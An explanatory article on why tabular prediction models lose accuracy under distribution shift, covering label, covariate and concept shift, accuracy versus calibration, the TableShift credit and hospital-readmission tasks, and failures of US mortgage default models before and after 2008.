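# Why prediction models built on past records lose accuracy when populations or conditions change: credit, health and public policy

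## How a model learns from past records, and what can change afterwards

A tabular model predicts an outcome from a table in which each row is a case and each column a recorded fact. Lenders use such models to estimate who will fall behind on a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will soon return, public agencies to estimate who has health coverage, and pollsters to estimate which respondents will vote. The model learns from cases with known outcomes, then predicts the unknown outcomes of new cases. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter for the prediction. Researchers call any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on a distribution shift. Such a shift can make an unchanged model much less accurate.

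### From a row to a decision

Dana, an invented applicant, asks a lender for a line of credit secured on her home. The lender's records show that her oldest account is 14 years old, she has made two late payments in the past three years, she is using 35% of her available credit, and she has had three recent credit inquiries. The lender has the same information about several thousand earlier borrowers, but for them it also knows whether they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Training a model means searching for a rule that links the recorded facts to that outcome.

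For years the usual tool for this was gradient-boosted trees, which practitioners build with software libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The training program builds a small decision tree, a short series of splits such as "more than one late payment?", and then adds more small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees combined. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, which is a network pretrained on many other tables, real or synthetic. It takes the lender's labelled rows as context and predicts new rows without retraining.

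Either way, the output is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Dana's is 0.10. If the model fits well, this means about 10 in 100 past borrowers with records like hers fell behind. The lender refuses anyone above 0.20, so Dana gets her credit.

The lender's choice of a 20% threshold depends on how it weighs refusing a good borrower against lending to a defaulter, which no statistic can settle. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain this kind of choice in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose advanced surgery when the risk is 10% or higher accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, using a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per true one, so the lender accepts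 refusing up to four good borrowers for each defaulter it avoids. This trade-off makes sense only if a score of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of 20%.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Here *x* stands for the recorded facts and *y* for the outcome. Then p(x) describes how common each combination of facts is, p(y) how common the outcome is (its base rate), and p(y|x) how likely the outcome is among people with the same recorded facts. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution p(x, y). Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), any such shift must involve a change in p(x), p(y|x) or both.

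In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, a lender opens a branch in a university town and receives more applicants with short credit histories, who default as often as such applicants always have. Dana's 10% is still right. Errors are more likely for kinds of people who were rare in the training records, because the model had few examples to learn from. Trees are especially prone to this because they give everyone beyond the last split the same answer. If hardly any past borrowers used more than 90% of their available credit, applicants at 91% and 99% may well get the same score.

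In label shift, the base rate p(y), the proportion of people with the outcome, changes. In the strict sense of the term, p(x|y) stays fixed, so the recorded characteristics of people with the outcome are distributed as before, and so are those of people without it. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an epidemic. A model learns from data collected at the onset, and preventive measures then make infection rarer, but the clinical picture of people who have the disease stays the same.

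Strict label shift also changes p(y|x). By Bayes' theorem, everyone's odds change by the same factor, the new base-rate odds divided by the old. If the share of defaulters among the lender's applicants rises from 20% to 60%, the base-rate odds go from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six. Dana's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, so her risk is now 40%, twice the lender's limit, but the model still estimates it at 10%.

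In concept shift, people with the same recorded facts now have a different chance of the outcome. In the strict sense, the distribution of those facts, p(x), stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in lending. Under strict label shift, the new base rate is enough to work out every new risk. It is not enough under concept shift, because the link between facts and outcome may have changed in one way for homeowners with long histories and in another for everyone else.

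Concept shift can also be undetectable in the data a user has. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of prior-data fitted networks (the family of tabular foundation models that includes TabPFN), researchers scrambled the outcome labels of test cases by a fixed scheme and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but their shift detector responded no more than it did without any shift, except on one dataset where the sampling had slightly altered the inputs. When they changed the base rate instead, the mix of inputs changed too, and the detector responded wherever that change was large. A lender who monitors only incoming applications would likewise miss a change in which applicants repay if the applicants themselves looked the same.

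Real changes do not always fit neatly into one of the three definitions. The 2021 credit-scoring paper gives rising wages as its example of covariate shift, but if prices rise too, an income of $50,000 no longer indicates the same ability to repay, so p(y|x) also changes. The definitions themselves can overlap. A single change may meet the usual conditions for both covariate shift and label shift, so *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates them by requiring that covariate shift also change p(x|y). *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a combined form, which arises when label shift and covariate shift occur one after the other. It notes that the two simple assumptions are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks.

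Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) say in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds. They therefore use "label shift" loosely, for any change in the base rate, whatever else changes with it, and admit in a footnote that this stretches the term. The looser usage is convenient because anyone with outcome data can measure a base rate, but a large "label shift" in their sense may include a good deal of concept shift.

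There is reason to expect concept shift especially in tables, because a row holds only the few facts that somebody chose to record, while a photograph contains most of what one needs to name the object in it. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that the facts left out may differ from place to place. For example, how common a disease is among people with identical records can depend on diet or poverty, which no column mentions. Similarly, the model gives the same prediction for two applicants with Dana's exact row, even if their risks differ because one lives in a town whose main employer is about to close.

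### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Whether a shift has done harm depends on what one measures, and the three usual measures can give three different answers.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right. It has two ingredients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model passes. Accuracy is their average, weighted by how many people of each sort there are:

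accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* concludes that an accuracy figure from one population may not carry over to another with a different prevalence. Suppose the lender's model has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 93%, and the base rate of default rises from 20% to 60% under strict label shift. Sensitivity and specificity do not change, because they depend only on how defaulters and repayers look on paper, but overall accuracy falls from 82.4% to 61.2%.

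| Per 1,000 applicants | Base rate 20% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 200 | 600 |
| Defaulters flagged (40%) | 80 | 240 |
| Repayers | 800 | 400 |
| Repayers passed (93%) | 744 | 372 |
| Correct decisions | 824 | 612 |
| Accuracy of the model | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy of "nobody defaults" | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy of "everybody defaults" | 20% | 60% |

Accuracy falls by 21.2 points even though the model classifies the same share of each group correctly as before. It is right about 93% of repayers but only 40% of defaulters, and each extra point of base rate replaces one repayer in every 100 borrowers with a defaulter. If sensitivity had been 93% and specificity 40%, the same change would have raised accuracy by 21.2 points.

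The share of approved applicants who default rises from 14% to 49% after the change, so the loss is not only an artefact of counting. Before the change, the lender approved 864 of every 1,000 applicants, and 120 of them defaulted. Afterwards, it approves 732, and 360 of them default.

The last two rows of the table show constant prediction, which means giving every case the same answer. A useful model must at least beat this, which is often harder than one expects. Van Calster and colleagues observe in their 2024 guidance that the more lopsided the outcome, the easier it is to outscore a model by declaring everyone low risk. Here the model's accuracy before the shift is 82.4%, only 2.4 points above the 80% from predicting that nobody defaults. After the shift, the better constant answer is "everybody defaults", which is right 60% of the time, and the model's margin falls to 1.2 points. However,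 a lender with only the old records would have chosen "nobody defaults", which is now right only 40% of the time. The model beats that rule by 21.2 points, so by this comparison it has held up rather well.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change it, even though every applicant would then fall far below the lender's 20% limit. Strict label shift does not change the AUC either, because the distribution of scores stays the same among defaulters and among repayers.

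A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, illustrate how much calibration can differ between models that rank people about equally well. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a test on 2 million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated, and with a 20% threshold it would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, overestimated risk and would select 206. Newer models can also differ in this way. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models of deep vein thrombosis with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, and finds that one (a random forest) overestimates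 risk over part of the range while another (a support vector machine) underestimates it.

The AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. If most of the very safe and very risky applicants stop applying, the lender is left with people in the middle, who are hard to tell apart. The ranking gets worse even if every predicted risk is correct. *Model-Based ROC Curve* describes this as a persistent difficulty in comparing a model's performance across two samples, because a different mix of cases and a fault in the model can both lower the curve.

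ADNEX illustrates all three measures on real patients. Its developers used records from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. It ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. At the 10% threshold it classified 79% of the women correctly. Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the scores to fit these patients. This kept the women in the same order and brought the probabilities closer to the truth, but it lowered accuracy at that threshold. The higher risk estimates put more women above the threshold, which caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unneeded operation equally. A fall in accuracy may therefore reflect a worse model, a different population, or a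 better model with a cautious threshold.

### How TableShift imitates a new population

Researchers need many tasks with the same rules to compare models under shift. TableShift, the benchmark that Gardner and colleagues published in 2023, contains 15 yes-or-no tasks built on real records from finance, education, public policy, health care and civic participation. Each task sets one population aside for testing. In the voting task, for example, models are trained on US survey respondents outside the South and tested on respondents from the South. Gardner and colleagues looked for divisions that could plausibly arise in practice, and kept only those on which well-tuned tree models showed a clear gap in accuracy between the two populations.

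The remaining population supplies three separate sets of rows, one for training, one for choosing a model's settings and one for a final test. The final test measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new people from the same population as the training data. Testing on the population set aside measures out-of-distribution accuracy. The task on public health insurance has about 4 million training rows, while the one on home equity credit has 2,220 training rows and only 278 in-distribution test rows. With 278 cases, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a small gap between the two accuracies on that task could be due to chance.

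The study compares 19 methods, including boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and training techniques designed to withstand shift. Each method gets 100 tuning trials per task. In each trial, a search program picks a combination of settings, such as tree depth or learning rate, then trains a model and scores it on in-distribution rows reserved for tuning. The best of the 100 models goes on to the final tests. Tuning and training use no data from the other population, not even unlabelled rows, because the study simulates a model builder who does not know where the model will be used.

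The headline figure is the shift gap:

shift gap = out-of-distribution accuracy − in-distribution accuracy

A negative gap means that accuracy fell. Both accuracies are measured on cases the model was not trained on, so the gap excludes the ordinary drop between memorised and fresh cases. It does include every effect of a changed base rate. The lender's model above would have a shift gap of −21.2 points, and a reader who saw only that number could not tell whether the base rate had changed or the model's rules had stopped working. The base rates that Gardner and colleagues list for both test populations therefore matter as much as the gaps, because readers can use them to work out how accurate constant prediction would have been.

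Later researchers can rerun the same comparisons because the TableShift software loads each dataset already divided. Loza and colleagues did so in 2026 with three of the tasks and nine tabular foundation models. Their figures are not interchangeable with those of the original study, however, because they report the gap in AUC and reverse the subtraction, so that a loss is positive. Under strict label shift, for example, the lender's model would show a loss of 21.2 points by the original study's measure and no loss in AUC.

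TableShift simulates deployment by leaving a group out of the training data, rather than by following a model that a lender, hospital or agency actually uses. The two populations in a task come from the same survey or file, with the same columns and the same definition of the outcome. Once a model is in use, forms are revised, coding habits change, and staff act differently because of its scores. *Validation is not enough* argues that, for clinical models in general, a test on held-out records, a later time window or another hospital estimates performance under conditions like those of the test, which routine care seldom preserves. In one respect the benchmark is harsher than practice, because it replaces the whole population at once, whereas most lenders and hospitals see newcomers arrive among people of the kind they already know.

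## Credit risk: predicting who will repay a loan

The TableShift credit task concerns home equity lines of credit, the kind of loan Dana applied for. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released anonymised credit-bureau records on 10,459 applicants for these loans. They requested between $5,000 and $150,000, according to Hugging Face's *HELOC* page. Each row contains 23 facts like those in Dana's file and records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years, the same outcome her lender used.

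One of the 23 facts is an "external risk estimate", a third party's score that *Heloc credits* describes as a consolidated indicator of risk markers. A higher score indicates a safer borrower. Gardner and colleagues separated the training and held-out populations at a score of 63. Positive cases make up 25.5% of the test rows from the training population and 56.9% of those from the held-out population.

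### Models that did no better than a constant answer

Twelve of the benchmark's 19 methods could run on this task, since the others need training data from several distinct groups.

| Method | Accuracy, training population | Accuracy, held-out population | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and seven others | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 73.4% | 53.8% | −19.6 |
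| CatBoost | 72.7% | 58.2% | −14.5 |
| LightGBM | 64.7% | 42.1% | −22.6 |
| Always "negative" | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 |
| Always "positive" | 25.5% | 56.9% | +31.4 |

XGBoost and seven other methods, most of them neural networks, have the same accuracy in both populations, to a tenth of a percentage point, as always answering "negative". They almost certainly gave that answer for everyone. The twelfth method, a neural network called ResNet, got one more of the 278 in-distribution cases right than the constant answer, and no method did better. Judged by accuracy, most of the models had learned nothing beyond the base rate, so they lost accuracy because the base rate changed, not because a useful pattern they had learned stopped working.

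The models may still have ranked people well. Accuracy here counts a case as predicted positive only if its predicted probability exceeds 50%, and when three-quarters of cases are negative, a sensible model may seldom predict a probability that high. A lender with a 20% limit, like Dana's, would approve some applicants and reject others based on the same scores.

CatBoost is the one exception, and a modest one. In the held-out population it beats XGBoost by 15.1 points, but it beats always answering "positive" by only 1.3. Nobody could have picked it out in advance, because on the in-distribution test it got about five fewer cases right than XGBoost. That difference is well within chance, but a builder going by it would have chosen XGBoost. The gap of −22.58 points that Gardner and colleagues list for the whole task is LightGBM's, even though LightGBM did worse than always answering "negative"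 in both populations.

It is unclear whether the models were trained on applicants who scored above 63 or on those who scored lower. According to the paper's task description, they were trained on the higher scorers, and a positive case is a borrower who fell behind. That is coherent, since safer borrowers should fall behind less often. However, the paper's summary table and the benchmark's website, TableShift's *Benchmark Datasets*, both give the target as repayment. If the positive cases are people who repaid, then the training group, where only 25.5% of cases are positive, must be the lower-scoring, riskier applicants.

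The group sizes also point that way. The training group has 2,776 applicants and the held-out group has 7,683. If the paper's description is right, nearly three-quarters of these homeowners scored below the cutoff for "high". It is more likely that nearly three-quarters scored above it, though group sizes and base rates alone cannot prove this.

The accuracy figures are the same whichever outcome counts as positive, but the practical failure differs. If positives are borrowers who fell behind, XGBoost predicts that nobody will fall behind, and a lender who followed it would approve the whole new group, 56.9% of whom would fall behind. If positives are borrowers who repaid, XGBoost predicts that nobody will repay, and the lender would refuse everyone, including the 56.9% who would have repaid. The second case also doesn't match the situation Gardner and colleagues wanted to imitate. They chose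 the split because marginalised groups in the United States tend to have lower credit scores, so it is important to know how a model built on high scorers treats low scorers.

Splitting the data by credit score changes the recorded characteristics of people with each outcome as well as the base rate, because the score summarizes much of the rest of the file. Under strict label shift, where those characteristics stay the same within each outcome, moving the cutoff from 50% to about 21% would be enough. The base-rate odds rise from 0.34 to 1.32, a factor of about 3.9, so anyone to whom a well-calibrated old model gave more than about 21% would now be more likely than not to be positive. With the split by credit score, a model that uses the score has no training examples from the other side of a score of 63. A model that leaves it out faces concept shift, because the missing score affects the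 risk.

After rows with no information are removed, OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) has 9,871 applicants, 52.0% with one outcome and 48.0% with the other. These proportions are a poor guide to default rates in ordinary lending, because FICO presumably chose roughly equal numbers of good and bad borrowers for the convenience of a modelling contest. Mortgages are a different product, but even in the worst year before the financial crisis, only about 12% of new US mortgages went 90 days overdue within two years.

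### Missing and late outcomes

Every applicant in FICO's file has a repayment outcome, so somebody must have lent them money. The file therefore can't show how applicants who were refused credit would have repaid, and lenders' own training data have the same limitation. One widely used file on OpenML covers 5,960 home equity loans, of which 1,189 (20%) ended in default or serious delinquency. Its description states that the data came from recent applicants who had been granted credit.

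This matters most when the earlier decisions used information that the table lacks. Suppose 100 people apply with exactly Dana's record, and 20 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them and refuses 20 who seem unreliable, 12 of whom would have defaulted. Of the 80 approved, 8 default. The records now show a 10% default rate for people like Dana, and a model trained on them will correctly reproduce that rate. If the lender then drops the interviews because the model is so accurate, it will lend to all 100, and 20 will default. For the model this is concept shift, even though the applicants are the same sort of people as before.

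Lenders also have to wait to learn which loans default. A lender that defines default over 24 months cannot finish labelling the loans it made in 2024 until the end of 2026. If it counted only the defaults seen so far, the training data would label loans that are about to default as good. A model trained at the start of 2027 on complete outcomes therefore reflects the applicants and lending standards of 2024 and earlier. The lender faces the same delay in finding out that the model has become inaccurate.

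Even FICO's 24-month window is short for home equity lines of credit. Borrowers can draw on such a line for a set period and must then pay it down. Qi and Scheule (2016), in *Home Equity Lines of Credit at End of Draw*, studied loans from the largest US mortgage servicers and found that default risk rises when the drawing period ends, and rises more when the required payment increases more. A borrower can therefore appear safe throughout the 24 months and run into trouble when the drawing period ends.

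### Subprime mortgages before the 2008 crisis

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that something similar to the abandoned interviews happened in the US subprime market, which served borrowers with weak credit. The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice called securitization, grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could check "hard" information such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio). They could not check a loan officer's impression that the applicant's job was insecure or the appraisal inflated, so they would not pay for it. A lender that planned to sell the loan therefore had little reason to spend money collecting this kind of information.

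If this is right, a model trained on loans made when lenders still investigated borrowers should underestimate defaults on later loans. The three economists fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to loans issued from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan. They compared its predictions with defaults within two years on loans issued from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the shortfall grew. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model's average prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low.

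The fall in house prices, which no lender could have seen in a borrower's file, might explain the model's errors. Rajan and colleagues tested this by retraining the model each year on all earlier loans, and then by also giving it the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan.

| Average shortfall in predicted default rate | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
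| Trained on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Retrained on all loans up to the year before | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Retrained, with later house prices supplied | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

House prices thus explain a good part of the failure, but not all of it. The retrained models also used data that no lender would have had at the time. The model for 2006 loans was trained on loans issued in 2005, whose two-year outcomes were not complete until 2007. A lender retraining on schedule would therefore have done worse than the second row of the table shows.

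Several other results fit the lost-information explanation. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. From 2003 onwards, the model's errors were larger for borrowers who had supplied little documentation of income or assets, the group a loan officer would have learned most about through conversation. Within the early period, models trained on preceding years predicted low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 with an average error close to zero.

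There is good evidence that lenders were not knowingly accepting riskier people because funding had become cheaper. If they had been, they should have charged those people more, and interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score should have spread out. Instead the spread narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. This is weaker evidence that securitization itself was the cause, because the data did not show how many loans each lender sold. The analysis also relies on a trend across the whole market, and other things were changing over the same years.

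The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes the incentive more broadly. Lenders came to favour loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics pointed to a worse borrower. Because lenders made money by choosing loans this way, the reported characteristics became less informative. The credit industry was late to notice. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusted its default model and raised the predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

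### Mortgage models after the crisis

The private market for securitized mortgages collapsed around 2008 and did not recover, so if securitization were the whole explanation, default models should have become reliable afterwards. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested this on millions of US mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including ordinary loans as well as subprime ones. They trained a model on each year's loans and used it to predict defaults among the loans of every year, which gave 169 combinations for each type of model. They calculated error as predicted defaults minus actual defaults, as a percentage of actual defaults. This tests calibration for the group as a whole and does not measure how well the model ranks individuals.

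Some versions of the model had "perfect foresight", meaning they used the actual changes in local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the 24 months after each loan. No lender has this information in advance, so these versions show how much error would remain even if economic forecasts were perfect.

| Training loans | Test loans | Perfect foresight? | Error, purchase mortgages | Error, refinance mortgages |
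|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2005 | 2015 | Yes | +109% | +86% |
| 2015 | 2005 | Yes | −74% | −55% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |

With a gap of only one year, the model in the first row missed more than a third of the defaults on purchase mortgages and about half of those on refinance mortgages. In practice the gap would have been longer, because nobody had complete outcomes for the 2006 loans until the end of 2008.

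The securitization theory does not easily explain the last row, where both years fall after the collapse and the model predicts too many defaults. Careless lending can explain why a model predicts too few defaults, but hardly why it predicts too many. Kiefer and Mayock therefore find the theory unsatisfying as a general account. The two studies do not really conflict, though, because lenders' incentives may well have caused the errors Rajan and colleagues describe in the years they studied, while other changes caused the later ones.

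Age alone does not seem to ruin these models. Without any foresight, the model trained on 2012 purchase mortgages was within 5% for 2013 loans and 20% too low for 2016 loans, and default rates hardly changed over those years. The model trained on 2007 loans overpredicted defaults for 2015 loans by 363%. The default rate on purchase mortgages was 11.8% for 2007 loans and only 1.4% for 2015 loans.

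Unlike in the home-equity benchmark, changing base rates do not fully explain this. Kiefer and Mayock also measured how much each recorded fact contributed to the prediction. Among 2007 loans, a borrower who put no money down was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among 2016 purchase loans, the difference was 0.9 points. Some shrinkage is inevitable when defaults become rarer, but if two borrowers had risks of 2% and 20% in 2007, applying the change in base-rate odds between those years would still leave a difference of about 3 points. This calculation is rough, since the mix of borrowers changed too, but it suggests that borrowing the full price of a house had become less dangerous relative to other risk factors. An owner in difficulty can sell and repay the loan when house prices are rising, but often cannot when they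 are falling.

Kiefer and Mayock similarly explain that people default mostly because of what happens after they borrow, such as losing a job or the house falling in value. Facts recorded at application help predict default only to the extent that they predict those later events, and the household survey data they examined indicate that this connection changes from year to year. Perfect foresight about county averages improves predictions, but it does not identify which households lost income.

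They also tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit much more complex patterns than a logistic regression. It usually did worse. That is evidence against the idea that the logistic regression was too rigid, but the two models' predicted defaults were counted differently. For the logistic regression, they added up predicted probabilities, so a hundred borrowers at 5% counted as five expected defaults. For the forest, they counted borrowers whom at least 70% of the trees classed as defaulters, a threshold they had tuned on loans from 2004. This kind of count can be far off when the overall default rate changes, even if the forest ranks borrowers well by risk. Training on a mix of good and bad years made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the forest.

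### Changes in what a credit file records

In the mortgage studies, a missed payment meant the same thing in the old and new records. For other US credit data, this stopped being true in March 2020. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law, generally required a lender that let a borrower postpone payments to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. If Dana had lost her job that April and her card company had let her postpone payments, her file would have shown no late payments, just like the file of someone who kept paying.

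Such a rule affects both a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts, because late payments are among the most important inputs and the outcome is usually defined as a payment 90 days late. A model trained on records from the relief period could rate people in Dana's position as safe, when in fact they had permission not to pay. A model trained on records from before it would score her clean file the same way as earlier clean files, and underestimate her risk once the relief ended. Both errors can occur without any change in how people behave when a bill is due.

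Federal student loans went through a longer version of this. The government suspended payments from March 2020 until the autumn of 2023, and for another year it kept missed payments from being reported to the credit bureaus. Serious delinquencies began to reappear on credit files in early 2025. Two borrowers with identical files in 2024, one paying her student loan and one not, could therefore look very different a few months later. The renewed reporting gave lenders better information, but it also suddenly changed the inputs to their models. Lenders commonly use the population stability index to compare the current spread of scores with an older one. It can detect a shift like this but does not show whether the borrowers or the reporting changed. A model trained only on files from the years of suspension would also have had almost no examples of how student-loan delinquency relates to repayment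 of other debts.

Home Credit, an international consumer lender, made stability part of the target in a public modelling contest that it ran in 2024 on the competition site Kaggle. The organisers calculated each entry's Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, separately for every week of loan applications, and fitted a straight line through the weekly values. The final score was

score = average Gini + 88 × min(0, slope) − 0.5 × standard deviation around the line

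A falling line lowered a model's score, but a rising line did not raise it. Ignoring the last term, a model that averages 0.70 but loses 0.001 a week receives a penalty of 0.088 and scores 0.612, less than a model that stays at 0.65 throughout. An ordinary accuracy contest has no such penalty for decay. However, an entrant whose model is declining can flatten the line by deliberately making the early predictions worse. And since the Gini coefficient, like the AUC, ignores calibration, a model could score very well while predicting half as many defaults as occur, which is roughly what happened with the refinance mortgages of 2007.

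## Hospital readmission: predicting which patients will return

A hospital can know within a month whether a discharged patient has come back, because hospitals usually count returns within 30 days, while a lender waits two years to find out whether Dana repaid. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, chose the 30-day limit because funding agencies often use it. An early return is expensive, and it can mean that the first treatment didn't work. Since October 2012, Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, has cut its payments to hospitals where too many patients return.

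Ray, a hypothetical 70-year-old with diabetes, is going home after five days in hospital with heart failure. A simple readmission risk score such as LACE would give him points for the length of his stay, his emergency admission, his other illnesses and his recent emergency visits. A machine-learning model estimates the same risk from more variables. If his score is high, a nurse may phone him, a pharmacist may check his medicines, or the hospital may book him an appointment within a week.

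How much a shift matters depends on how the hospital chooses which patients to phone. If it phones the 50 with the highest scores each week because that is all its staff can manage, only the ranking matters. If it phones everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, calibration matters too, and nurses will have more patients to call than they can handle if the model overestimates risk.

### Training without emergency patients

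The TableShift readmission task uses records of diabetic inpatients from 130 US hospitals and hospital networks between 1999 and 2008. The records list 21 admission sources, such as a physician's referral or a transfer from another hospital. Gardner and colleagues trained models on patients from 20 of these sources and held out those who came through the emergency room for testing.

Gardner and colleagues had in mind a hospital that starts using its model on patients from a new source, or one that could not collect data on emergency patients when it built the model. Few real hospitals would be in either position with emergency patients, who make up 57% of the rows. Gardner and colleagues chose this group after trying several others. When a task had no obvious way to divide the data, they picked the division on which tree models lost the most accuracy, so the result is closer to a bad case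 than a typical one.

| Method | Accuracy, other sources | Accuracy, emergency room | Shift gap (points) | Lead over "no readmission", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NODE (a tree-like neural network) | 65.9% | 62.4% | −3.5 | 7.5, then 11.8 |
| CatBoost | 65.9% | 61.8% | −4.1 | 7.5, then 11.2 |
| LightGBM | 65.8% | 59.8% | −6.0 | 7.4, then 9.2 |
| XGBoost | 65.1% | 60.5% | −4.6 | 6.7, then 9.9 |
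| Always "no readmission" | 58.4% | 50.6% | −7.8 | – |

LightGBM's accuracy fell by six percentage points after the shift, but the accuracy of always predicting "no readmission" fell by 7.8, so the model's lead over that constant prediction grew. The more serious weakness is that even before the shift, on new patients like those in its training data, the model was only 7.4 points more accurate than the constant prediction.

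In the training population, 41.6% of patients returned, compared with 49.4% of emergency patients. Under strict label shift, only this share changes, while the recorded traits of patients who return, and of those who don't, are distributed as before. This would explain NODE's 3.5-point loss of accuracy if the model had correctly classified about 40% of the patients who returned and about 85% of those who did not, which is an ordinary pattern for a weak model. To explain LightGBM's six-point loss, those figures would have to be 21% and 98%, and about 87% of the returns it predicted would have to be correct. Such cautious and precise predictions are unlikely for an outcome this hard to predict. LightGBM probably lost accuracy for other reasons as well, perhaps because emergency patients return at different rates from training patients with the same recorded facts.

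On the in-distribution test, NODE, CatBoost and LightGBM were fewer than ten correct predictions apart out of 4,287, so a model builder could not have foreseen that NODE would do better on the emergency patients. On those patients, NODE was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than LightGBM, a difference far too large to be chance with about 51,000 test cases.

A change of hospital can affect a model's accuracy less than a change in the kind of patient. For another TableShift task, predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in intensive care, Gardner and colleagues first separated the records by hospital. Well-tuned models showed no gap in accuracy, so the researchers divided the patients by length of stay instead.

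### Thirty days or any time?

Gardner and colleagues describe the outcome as readmission within 30 days, but their base rates are much too high for that. Strack and colleagues, who compiled the file, recorded whether each stay was followed by a return in under 30 days, a later return, or no recorded return. For their own analysis, they kept only each patient's first stay and removed patients who died or went to a hospice. Of the remaining 69,984 stays, 6,459 (9.2%) led to a return within 30 days.

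The benchmark includes repeat stays, which could raise its readmission rate but can't fully explain it. The full file at the UCI Machine Learning Repository has 101,766 stays, 31,782 more than Strack and colleagues analysed. Even if every extra stay had led to a return within 30 days, the file would contain only 38,241 early returns. The benchmark's base rates imply about 45,800 positive cases in its 99,493 rows, so some of them must be returns after 30 days.

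The likely explanation is a mix-up between two versions of the outcome. Fairlearn's *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset*, a guide to the same records, lists one yes-or-no column for a return within 30 days and another for any return, and the benchmark's rates fit the second. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) seems to contain the same error. It also describes a 30-day outcome but counts 51% of non-emergency patients and 44% of emergency patients as readmitted. Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, list a higher rate for emergency patients than for the others.

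The choice of outcome changes the size of the shift. Among the first stays that Strack and colleagues analysed, 9.6% of emergency patients and about 8.8% of the others returned within 30 days, a difference in base rates of 0.8 points instead of 7.8. Because this outcome is so rare, a model using the benchmark's 50% cutoff would predict no readmission for nearly everyone. That prediction would be right for about 90% of emergency patients and 91% of the rest, so the model would lose about a point of accuracy. The six-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the loss a hospital would see with a 30-day score.

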